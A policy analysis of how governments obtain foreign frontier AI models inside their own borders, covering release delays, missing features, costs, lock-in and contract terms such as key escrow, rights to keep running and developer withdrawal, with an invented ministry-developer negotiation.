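FOTI responds that isolated systems still need regular updates and maintenance from the American supplier. If sanctions ended these, "the long-term reliability and safety of the technology is at risk", according to the researchers quoted in *Europe’s armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds* (Sawers, 2026). This fairly describes a slow decline, which is very different from a sudden shutdown because an army can move its systems with a year's warning but not with 90 minutes'.

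Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon did not immediately reply when Euronews asked them about the study. Google has written elsewhere, in Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world*, that it cannot remotely access or shut down its air-gapped cloud, which it designed "to remain disconnected in perpetuity". In Capgemini's *Tuning the sovereignty dial*, a Google executive says that nobody can "push a button" on the French partner-operated cloud. Both statements concern remote shutdown, but FOTI's researchers were asking about maintenance. S3NS, the French operator, intercepts each Google update and quarantines it first, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. This protects customers if an update is harmful, but not if the updates stop.

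## What does the country get, and how dependent does it become?

A foreign model run inside a customer country is usually older than the one its developer sells online, and it has fewer features. The size of the gap depends on the supplier.

### How late do the models arrive?

Google has the longest record of offering on-premises models. When it announced in 2025 that customers would be able to run Gemini 2.5 Pro on their own premises, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered this for its latest models, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. The Gemini 2.5 models became generally available online in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reports that Google began to offer Gemini on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud on 27 August, about two months later. Connected customers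 got a preview on 3 September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025).

The next generation took longer. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Flash* dates that model's online preview to 17 December 2025, and Sambi announced the "latest Gemini Flash models" for connected customers on 22 April 2026. If that meant Gemini 3 Flash, the wait was four months. But in June, Google Cloud's technical description of the connected service still listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was by then a year old. The announcement and the description can both be right, because the first concerned servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the second covers a server with the older H200. A ministry that bought early may therefore have to buy new machines to get the newer model.

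Buyers of the air-gapped version can find out even less. In June, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed only two models for it, both of which turn text into numbers so that software can search and sort documents. The list is incomplete, because Google also sells Gemini on these systems, and a ministry would have to ask which version of Gemini it would get.

Google launched its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026, as Deutscher reports in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (2026), but has given no date for making it available on customers' own machines. In November it promised to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, the version of its cloud that local partners operate, but again gave no date. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) adds that Google told partners not to promise customers that existing certificates would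 cover the new service. In strictly regulated countries such as France, each deployment will need its own approval.

In the UAE, OpenAI began with GPT-5.2 in August 2026, eight months after releasing it online, and has since moved to the GPT-5.6 family. GPT-5.6 reached the UAE two to five months after OpenAI gave it to vetted partners in June 2026. It is no longer OpenAI's newest model.

Those are the models for ChatGPT. Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توفر حلول «استضافة الاستدلال» في الإمارات* reports that the August launch also included the API, through which a customer's own software sends requests. In August the API in the UAE, like ChatGPT, offered only GPT-5.2, and OpenAI now describes API residency in separate documentation. A health ministry building its own tool to summarise patient records would use the API, so it should check that documentation before counting on GPT-5.6.

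| Service | Model | Online release | Arrival in-country | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, air-gapped | Gemini 2.5 | June 2025 | August 2025 | About 2 months |
| Google, connected | Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | September 2025 (preview) | Under 3 months |
| Google, connected, Blackwell chips | Probably Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 (preview) | April 2026 (preview) | About 4 months |
| Google Cloud Dedicated | Gemini, version unknown | – | Promised without a date | Unknown |
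| OpenAI in the UAE | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | August 2026 | 8 months |
| OpenAI in the UAE | GPT-5.6 | June 2026 (vetted partners) | By late November 2026 | 2 to 5 months |

Microsoft and Amazon have no comparable record. The models Microsoft documents for its isolated product are open-weight, and the model list for Amazon's clouds for intelligence agencies is apparently classified. Amazon's offer of Claude in customers' data centres is a connected service that was announced only days ago, 15 months after Google made Gemini available on isolated machines.

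Even a short delay can leave a customer behind most of the time. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months and each one reaches the ministry four months late. The ministry then has the current model for only two months in every six. If the supplier skips every other version to save work on site, the ministry is behind for ten months in every twelve. This might matter little for a tool that summarises letters, but it would matter more for a team that defends government networks, because attackers can use the newest models online.

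### Missing features

The current limits on OpenAI's UAE service mainly affect newer features. Customers who keep inference in the country cannot use these:

- workspace agents;
- inference residency for "dots", OpenAI's personal agents, which have it only in Europe and the United States;
- internal search, which looks things up in OpenAI's own index without going to the web;
- improved memory, although ordinary saved memories still work;
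- GPT-Live, for which the older Advanced Voice can stand in.

In August the list also included image generation and ChatGPT Work, but OpenAI has since removed both from it. The gap is closing, but the agents, the features most likely to change how an office works, are still missing. ChatGPT Sites, which lets users publish small websites, works in the UAE, but OpenAI applies its regional storage only to American and European customers.

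Google's connected service has its own limits. It lists a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled "128k", which normally means a single prompt can hold about 128,000 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write). Online, Gemini 3 Flash accepts up to a million tokens of audio in one prompt. A long hospital file that fits into one prompt online might have to be split up on the ministry's machine. According to the preview notes, installing a model also sometimes fails, the software's access keys expire after 14 days, and customers must contact Google to shut down a project. An IT department can work around these problems, but the service is more trouble to run than one used through a browser.

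### What do the suppliers charge?

An evaluation set-up of the air-gapped version of Google's cloud starts at 300,000 dollars a month, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*. A production system needs at least four racks, and Google quotes the price individually. The ministry can first try the system over a remote login or on test equipment delivered to its own site.

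For the connected version, Google Cloud charges from 35 dollars a month per virtual processor (vCPU), with a minimum of 96 vCPUs, or 3,360 dollars a month, for each site. A five-year commitment lowers that minimum to 1,344 dollars a month. These fees cover the software that manages the machines. The customer buys the server separately, and Google's price for Gemini is available only on request, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API pricing*.

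That server is a specific Dell machine with eight H200 chips, two Intel processors and two terabytes of ordinary memory, and Gemini does not run on any other configuration. The customer has to buy and install the server before ordering Gemini, and a Google technician then visits to set up the software. Cirrascale promises "no capability compromise" for its hosted version but gives no price, model version or speed.

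OpenAI includes data residency in its Enterprise and Edu plans at no extra cost and lists no separate price for inference residency.

### A government of 50,000 officials

Suppose a government wants to give a model to 50,000 officials. ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company, has already given ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex to 40,000 people, according to Gulf News' *80% of young adults use ChatGPT weekly, OpenAI executive says* (2026).

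Each official sends 20 requests a day, and each request uses 2,000 tokens, 1,600 of input and 400 of output. For 50,000 officials, that makes 2 billion tokens a day, or about 70,000 a second over eight working hours. Officials don't spread their requests evenly, so the system should be able to handle twice that rate, about 140,000 a second.

The number of servers depends on how fast each one is, and Google gives no speed for Gemini on its certified machine, so the table covers three possible speeds. The costs are based on a server price of 400,000 dollars, a server life of four years, two spare servers, and a million dollars a year for staff and premises. The server price is a guess. Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase in Abu Dhabi works out at about 30,000 dollars per H100 equivalent, or 240,000 dollars for eight, but a government buying a few machines would pay more than a campus buying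 a quarter of a million. The electricity cost is based on all six of the server's 2,800-watt power supplies running at full load all year, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. This comes to about 22,000 dollars a year per server, which is certainly too high.

| Assumed speed of one server | Servers, with two spares | Price of the servers | Yearly cost before Google's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens a second | 30 | $12.0 million | $4.7 million |
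| 10,000 tokens a second | 16 | $6.4 million | $3.0 million |
| 30,000 tokens a second | 7 | $2.8 million | $1.9 million |

*Gemini 4 Argon on Vertex AI* (Aleinikov, 2026) prices remote access to a newer Gemini model, now in restricted preview, at 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written. The officials' million requests would cost 3,200 dollars a day for reading and 4,000 for writing. Over 250 working days, this comes to 1.8 million dollars a year, or 3 dollars a month for each official. Remote access would therefore cost about as much as the fastest local servers do before Google's fee is added, and the government would get a newer model.

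Ready-made subscriptions would cost far more. Gemini Enterprise starts at 30 dollars per user per month, according to eWeek's *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock*, or 18 million dollars a year for 50,000 people. That price includes a finished application, which a government paying by the token would have to build.

Remote access is cheap partly because the supplier shares its machines among many customers. The government's 16 servers would sit idle at night and at weekends, and over a year they would produce only about a tenth of the tokens they could. The government could use some of the spare time for other work, such as summarising old archives overnight.

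Use could also grow quickly, because an agent that reads files, writes code and tests it uses many more tokens than a summary does. At ten times the use, remote access would cost 18 million dollars a year. Local servers would cost the same, again before Google's fee, if each handled 10,000 tokens a second. The remote customer would only have to pay the larger bill, but the local customer would need about 140 servers. It would have to order them months ahead and, in some countries, wait for an American export licence.

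So local machines need not cost much more than remote access if Google's fee is modest. The government should get that quote first, because the fee could change the result more than anything else in the calculation. The only published figure for an isolated site is much higher. A year of the evaluation set-up alone would cost $3.6 million, twice the cost of remote access for the whole civil service.

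### Fitting the model to local language, law and values

A customer can adapt a closed model most simply by adding instructions and documents to each request, such as a ministry's style guide or the text of a law. The developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a limited set of examples. Only someone with the weights can make deeper changes, for instance by training the model on a large body of new text.

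*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the second method. OpenAI adjusts the finished model to make better use of dialect samples already in its training data, because retraining a model for each country would cost too much. This should work well for Gulf Arabic, which people write a great deal online, but less well for a language with little written text to draw on. That may be why Iceland gave OpenAI data rather than just asking for a localised version.

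Under OpenAI's rules, if a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. It must also identify anything added. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where a user who asks about gay rights might see a message that the request violates local law. The user would at least know to look elsewhere.

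According to one person who worked on the UAE version, the country hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. On the day Albergotti's article appeared, OpenAI published its approach to localisation, which says that local versions may not change the substance or balance of the facts. But that commitment covers products OpenAI offers directly to consumers, and officials told Albergotti that the UAE version was for the government's own use. It is therefore unclear whether the rule would apply if an Emirati civil servant asked about a jailed critic. It is also unclear whether OpenAI and G42 finished the version.

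In every deployment, OpenAI forbids using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, targeted exclusion or manipulation, or to erode people's participation in civic life. A chatbot that steered officials towards one political line might break the rule on manipulation, but OpenAI would decide whether it did. OpenAI also keeps revising its rules, so a country that accepts today's limits has no guarantee that they will stay the same.

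These disputes hardly matter for most public services. In Estonia, for example, OpenAI is testing a version of ChatGPT for students that follows the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

A country that wants full control over a model's behaviour has to start from open weights, and many do. Meinhardt and colleagues find that most localisation projects adapt American open-weight models, and they mention N-ATLAS, a model for African languages that the Nigerian government developed with the company Awarri. Adapting open weights gives a government more power over the model, including the power to make it lie, but no power over what citizens install for themselves. Albergotti expects governments to find AI harder to censor than social media because open models are becoming small enough to run on phones.

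### The charge of lock-in

Meinhardt and colleagues argue that sovereign AI products more often rearrange a country's dependence than remove it, partly because the American companies' strongest rivals are also American. A ministry that switches from Google to Microsoft still depends on a company subject to the US government.

One way to test the charge is to ask how long the service would last without its supplier. Gemini on the connected version of Google Distributed Cloud would last 30 minutes. Google checks the protected machines continuously over the internet, and if the connection fails for longer than that, they shut down until it returns. A cut cable could therefore stop the service even on a machine in the ministry's own basement. The customer also needs a subscription to an Intel service that supports the checks. With Google Cloud Dedicated, Google says the local operator could keep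 the system going for up to 12 months without any connection and could block updates in an emergency. An isolated site has no fixed limit, though its hardware ages and its security flaws accumulate.

A supplier's ordinary business decisions can affect even an isolated customer. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026) give a year's notice that Google will discontinue two managed database services on its isolated systems on 29 June 2027. The disruption should be modest, because Google offers a replacement for one and customers can continue to run the other, Oracle, themselves. But customers have to make these changes on Google's timetable. Under Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, customers who do not have Google run the system receive new versions only during their subscription.

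Supporters of open models think a country can avoid much of this dependence. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* argues that a nation can secure its access by joining the global open-source community instead of building everything itself. It attributes the spread of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi partly to the wish for an alternative to the leading American companies. geopolitique.eu's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026) calls openness a third way for middle powers, and defines it strictly, as the freedom to use, study, modify and share a model.

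Many open-weight models fall short of that definition. A country that downloads one can run and modify it, but without the training data and code it cannot fully study how the model came to behave as it does or build the next version. It also depends on the developer to keep releasing weights. If Moonshot stopped, everyone with Kimi K3 could keep it but would have to find a successor elsewhere. The chips still come from abroad. Meinhardt and colleagues report that American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's purchase of its first supercomputer.

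OpenAI replies that only a few countries can develop frontier models, so most should adapt the best ones available. Its critics largely accept the premise. geopolitique.eu says that no country except China and the United States can aspire to control every layer of AI technology. But OpenAI's conclusion doesn't follow, because a country can adapt an open model without being able to build a frontier one. OpenAI's stronger argument is that open models are less capable. In the July test of hacking skill, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, and a country that used only open models would face a similar gap in some of its work.

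Many countries will probably use more than one kind of system. Rod Solaimani, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the Middle East and Central Asia, calls the choice between on-premises and cloud systems, or between open and closed models, a "false binary". He has a commercial interest in that view, but Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which comes from outside the industry, reaches a similar one. It predicts that countries will combine assured access to foreign models with domestic or modified open ones in case that access fails.

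Such a combination reduces dependence only if the customer can actually switch, and how easily it can switch depends on what it has built. The health ministry's summariser turns a letter into a paragraph, which almost any capable model can do. If doctors have corrected 10,000 summaries and the ministry has kept the corrections, it can use them to adapt a different model. It would lose any fine-tuning the developer did, because that is part of the developer's model. The ministry owns the connected server and could run an open-weight model on it instead.

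ADNOC is deepening its use of OpenAI's models, which it applies to planning oil fields, making drilling decisions and estimating reserves. The two companies are also working on an "intelligence layer" that checks whether employees' questions match the labels and terminology in ADNOC's internal data. If ADNOC owns that mapping in a format other software can read, it can take the mapping to a competitor of OpenAI. Otherwise, it would have to rebuild the mapping, along with the working habits of 40,000 people. The claim that customers become locked in is largely right for an organisation like this, wherever the machines are located.

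The government with 50,000 officials could partly protect itself against losing the closed model at fairly low cost. One additional server, at the assumed speed of 10,000 tokens a second, could run an open-weight model on one request in twenty, so that staff could compare the two models' answers every day. If the closed model became unavailable, that server could handle about a seventh of the normal load, so the government would need to decide beforehand which requests go first.

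## Which contract terms give each side more control?

A government can set up an open-weight model as a fallback without asking anyone, but almost everything else it wants when using a closed model depends on terms the developer has to accept. No complete contract for a frontier model that a foreign developer runs inside a customer country seems to be public. The closest sources are Microsoft's terms for European governments, the clause American agencies use to buy language models, and press reports on a leaked Israeli cloud contract.

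A contract term is most useful when the machines running the AI are set up to enforce it. Otherwise the ministry mainly gets a claim for damages, which does not restore the service when it stops.

### A duty to fight foreign orders

In April 2025 Microsoft (2025) promised European governments that it would contest in court any government's order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Since September 2025 the promise has been part of Microsoft's standard data protection terms, so eligible customers get it without negotiating. Microsoft's list of eligible customers covers the national, federal and regional governments of EU members, candidate countries, Britain and a few other European states, plus the European Commission. It leaves out Malaysian ministries and the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor reportedly lost his Microsoft email after American sanctions.

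Keeping the promise would mean legal fees for Microsoft and perhaps some lost goodwill in Washington, which helps explain why Microsoft could offer it so widely. But a company generally has to obey an order while it challenges it, unless a judge suspends the order. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with one in June 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2025), from a firm of independent analysts, says the promise's value depends on the American judicial system. The blog post flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers* adds that the sanctions order in the court's case overrides contracts signed before it. Its writer is not a lawyer, but American sanctions orders normally include such wording.

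A ministry could also ask the supplier to seek a suspension of the order within a day of receiving it, apply for an export licence on the ministry's behalf, and keep supplying anything the order doesn't cover, such as an older model. These promises would add little to the supplier's costs. The ministry needs them from the developer as well as the cloud company. Microsoft's duty to sue binds only Microsoft and its subsidiaries, so OpenAI would not have to sue over an order against a GPT model.

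### Code and weights in a third party's hands

Software buyers have long used escrow, in which a neutral third party keeps a copy of the supplier's code and releases it on agreed conditions. In 2025, Microsoft similarly promised to keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners legal rights to use them.

Microsoft's statements do not confirm that the repository exists yet, though Chavez treats it as already in place. In February 2026, Microsoft still wrote that it "will store" the copies there (Microsoft, 2026). That April, *One year on*, a review of the commitments by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reported progress on the other continuity measures but did not mention the repository.

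The agreement with Delos is more specific. ITdaily's *Microsoft Makes a Pact with SAP* reports that Delos would take over affected customers' work and get access to the source code. TechRadar calls the agreement a memorandum of understanding, which is often less binding than a full contract. Delos was still building its cloud when it signed in November 2025, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*.

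A contract's protection depends on exactly which events trigger it. Under Microsoft's 2025 promise, partners step in if a court requires Microsoft to suspend services. The Delos agreement applies if a non-European government restricts services to particular European customers. The June order came from the US commerce secretary rather than a court, so a similar order against Microsoft would trigger the Delos agreement but, read literally, not the 2025 promise. Neither covers a supplier that goes bankrupt or leaves for commercial reasons, as OpenAI did with its British data-centre project. A ministry should therefore list in the contract every event that releases the copy.

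Depositing model weights with a third party is much harder for a developer than depositing code, because a thief with suitable hardware could use a stolen model the same day. No developer is known to have deposited a frontier model's weights this way for a foreign customer.

A developer could instead deposit part of the key, since the encrypted weights are already in the host country. A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key into three shares, any two of which recover it. Each share is a point on a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key. Two shares are enough to determine the line and therefore the key, but one share alone reveals nothing because it is compatible with every possible key.

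Suppose the key is 42, the slope is 30, and numbers wrap round at 97. The three shares are 42 + 30 = 72, 42 + 60 = 102, which wraps to 5, and 42 + 90 = 132, which wraps to 35. Doubling the first share and subtracting the second recovers the key, since 144 − 5 = 139, which wraps to 42. Real keys use numbers of up to 78 digits.

The ministry, the developer and an escrow agent would each hold one share of the key needed to start the model, and any two shares would be enough. Normally the ministry and the developer would use theirs. If the developer withdrew, the agent would supply its share instead, and if the ministry broke the rules, the developer and the agent would both withhold theirs. The shares must be combined only inside a server that has passed attestation, or the ministry could keep the whole key. Someone who forged the attestation could still get the key, so the developer would also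 want evidence that nobody had opened the server.

Escrow gives less protection against an export order than against a commercial withdrawal. The June order also covered re-exports, and the American government might treat an agent's release of a key share as a re-export. An agent with no American business would have less to fear, but the only sure protection is a whole key already on the site.

### A right to keep running

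The strongest known example of this term is in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that Google and Amazon won in 2021 to supply the Israeli government with cloud and AI services for an initial seven years. *No restrictions and a secret wink*, an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian that The Wire republished, describes leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. According to the documents, the companies may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if that use breaches their terms, and would face heavy financial penalties if they did. Google says that its terms of service govern the contract.

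This term removes the supplier's main sanction against misuse. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military department had uploaded about 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 for facial recognition. According to Biometric Update's *Amazon’s facial recognition safeguards face questions over Israeli military surveillance*, this does not prove a breach of Amazon's rules, but it is unclear whether Amazon could act alone if a breach had occurred.

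Microsoft, which has separate contracts with Israel, was able to disable some of the defence ministry's storage and AI subscriptions in September 2025, after finding evidence that supported reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that Israel planned to move the recordings to Amazon. Having a second supplier would keep a hospital's service going after an unjust cut-off, but it would also weaken the first supplier's power to stop abuse.

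Israel had unusual bargaining power because large companies were competing for one big contract, and the winners' acceptance of its terms reportedly helped them beat Microsoft. The American government has had less success with a similar demand. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, published a draft clause in March 2026. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* explains that suppliers would have had to grant an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful government purpose, overriding their own terms. According to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026), models could not have refused requests because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the agency pulled back from the broad licence in June. A mid-sized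 state is unlikely to get such a licence just by asking.

The right is also weaker where the supplier runs the machines. If Google stopped serving Israel, the contract would give Israel a claim for money, whereas a ministry with a working copy and a key on its own site could keep using the system.

### Staff, tests and notice

Microsoft lets only local partners operate two of its clouds, Bleu and Delos. Its ordinary European cloud offers a weaker version, in which staff who live in Europe approve and watch every remote session by an engineer elsewhere and record it in a log that reveals tampering. But those staff work for Microsoft, so the parent company can still give them instructions. When only local staff have access, repairs take longer and the model's developer depends on people it did not hire.

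Microsoft's customers also have a right to audit it, "provided the necessary conditions are met", and governments can read its source code at secure centres, including one in Ireland. In 2025 the company said it would hire an independent auditor to verify its European commitments, but the review a year later contains no findings from such an auditor.

A health ministry would learn little from source code about how a model summarises a cardiologist's letter, so the right to test the model matters more than access to the code. The final version of the GSA clause, in force since 19 October 2026, grants this right. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that agencies may run automated tests for truthfulness, bias, safety and anything else they choose, and may suspend use at any time. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers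 must also keep an audit trail summarising the steps a system recorded, such as searches, and report security incidents within 72 hours. A large set of test answers could help a customer train a rival model, so a developer would probably want to limit the volume of testing and ban the use of the answers for training.

The clause also covers notice of changes to the model, planning for the end of the contract and the return of data, according to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). It makes suppliers responsible even for models they do not control. The same problem arises in a partner-operated cloud. A local firm can safely promise its customers six months' notice only if the developer has promised the firm at least six months. Long notice costs the developer money because it has to keep supporting an old model for a few customers. Google's year of notice for two database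 services on its isolated systems is a reasonable benchmark.

### What the developer can ask for

Site inspections help reveal secret copying, but they require the host to let foreign engineers into a secure building. The host will want to escort them and keep them away from its data. OpenAI's published security statement mentions auditing but not site visits. The UAE has accepted audits and joint oversight in return for American chips, which suggests that a state will agree to inspections if it wants the product enough.

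OpenAI's veto over which staff get access protects the weights, but a host could limit the veto by asking that OpenAI give reasons and decide by a deadline.

A developer can sometimes enforce limits on use without reading prompts. When Microsoft investigated the Israeli defence ministry, it relied on its own e-mails, financial statements and internal messages, and on figures for the ministry's storage and AI use. Amazon's AI policy requires customers to explain their intended uses when asked. A health ministry could agree to report its uses and monthly totals routinely, which would give the developer similar evidence without exposing patients' records.

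OpenAI's reviews before each deployment allow it to provide weaker models to less secure sites. A ministry that accepts an older model should ask for a lower price and a written list of the security requirements it must meet to qualify for the next model.

**A right to withdraw** gives the developer more control. OpenAI can end its Pentagon contract if the government breaks its terms. A right to leave for any reason is far worse for the customer. The June version of the GSA clause gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end a contract for cause. A ministry could ask for the same protection before a developer withdraws, although the developer would want an exception for serious abuse.

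### Terms that cannot both hold

A contract can give the ministry a right to keep running the model and the developer a right to withdraw it, as long as the two rights don't apply to the same event. For example, the developer might be entitled to stop the model if the ministry uses it for persecution, while the ministry might be entitled to keep it if the developer merely wants to leave the market.

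Sole local access conflicts with staff approval in the same way, because the ministry does not control access alone if someone else can reject its administrators. Long notice periods conflict with urgent repairs. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the developer will want to replace it that day, but the ministry will want to test the replacement first.

A contract term can also conflict with the law. Under the Nimbus contract, Google and Amazon reportedly have to warn Israel in code if a foreign court obtains its data and forbids them to disclose this. They would pay Israel a sum based on the country's dialling code, so 1,000 shekels would mean the United States and 3,900 Italy. If even that revealed too much, they would pay 100,000 shekels. Israeli officials noted that their demands "might collide" with American law. Amazon says it has no process for getting round confidentiality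 orders, and Google denies evading its legal obligations.

American procurement terms can affect other countries' contracts. Suppliers to US federal agencies must disclose whether a model has changes that a foreign government requested. A developer might therefore keep a host country's version separate from the one it sells to those agencies, and charge the host for the extra work.

### A negotiation between a ministry and a developer

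In this invented case, a country of 20 million people outside Europe, on good terms with Washington, wants a closed American model for its health ministry and tax office. It offers $5 million a year for five years and will buy the servers itself. The health ministry most fears that hospital summaries will suddenly stop, while the developer most fears that someone will copy the weights or that the police will get access to the model.

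| Issue | Ministry's opening demand | Developer's opening demand | Illustrative settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The newest, within a month of release | Two generations old | One generation old, at a lower price |
| Network link | None | Full remote access | Only key approvals and updates, which ministry staff install |
| Key | Whole key on site | Whole key abroad | Three shares, with an escrow agent in a third country |
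| Administrators | Ministry staff only | The developer approves everyone | Ministry staff; the developer has 14 days to object with reasons |
| Use | Any lawful purpose | Named uses, with all prompts monitored | Health and tax only; the national audit office reads the logs, and the developer gets monthly totals |
| Inspection | None | At any time | Two planned visits a year and one at 48 hours' notice |
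| Retirement of a model | Never | 30 days' notice | 12 months' notice |
| Withdrawal | Never | For any reason | Depends on the reason |

A thief would gain less from the older model, so the developer can accept local administrators and an escrow agent that it would refuse for its best model. Excluding the police also lets the developer accept monthly totals instead of reading prompts.

The server asks for a new approval every week, and each approval lasts 30 days. If the developer stops approving, the ministry has at least 23 days left. An arbitrator has 14 days to decide whether the ministry seriously broke the rules. If it did not, the agent has the remaining nine days to send its share, and the ministry can then run the model for another 24 months. That should be long enough to write a tender (six months), award it (nine) and test the replacement (six). For lesser breaches, the developer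 first has to give the ministry 30 days to fix them.

If the developer leaves for commercial reasons, it also pays 25 per cent of the contract's value, or 6.25 million dollars. That percentage comes from the GSA clause, which caps a supplier's liability for decommissioning costs at 25 per cent of the order after a termination for cause. The payment would cover a new supplier's fee for 15 months at the same price.

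A repeat of the June order would strain this settlement. The developer would stop sending approvals that evening, but the model would keep running for at least 23 days. The agent might then refuse to release its share for fear of American penalties. The ministry would have those 23 days to move its work to its open-weight fallback.

The developer's risk is a change of government. Suppose a new interior minister orders the health ministry to search patient records for people who took part in protests. The audit office should notice this in the logs, but the minister might replace the office's head first. The developer would see only a rise in the monthly totals, and it would have to persuade the arbitrator that ordinary demand, such as from a busy flu season, didn't explain the rise.
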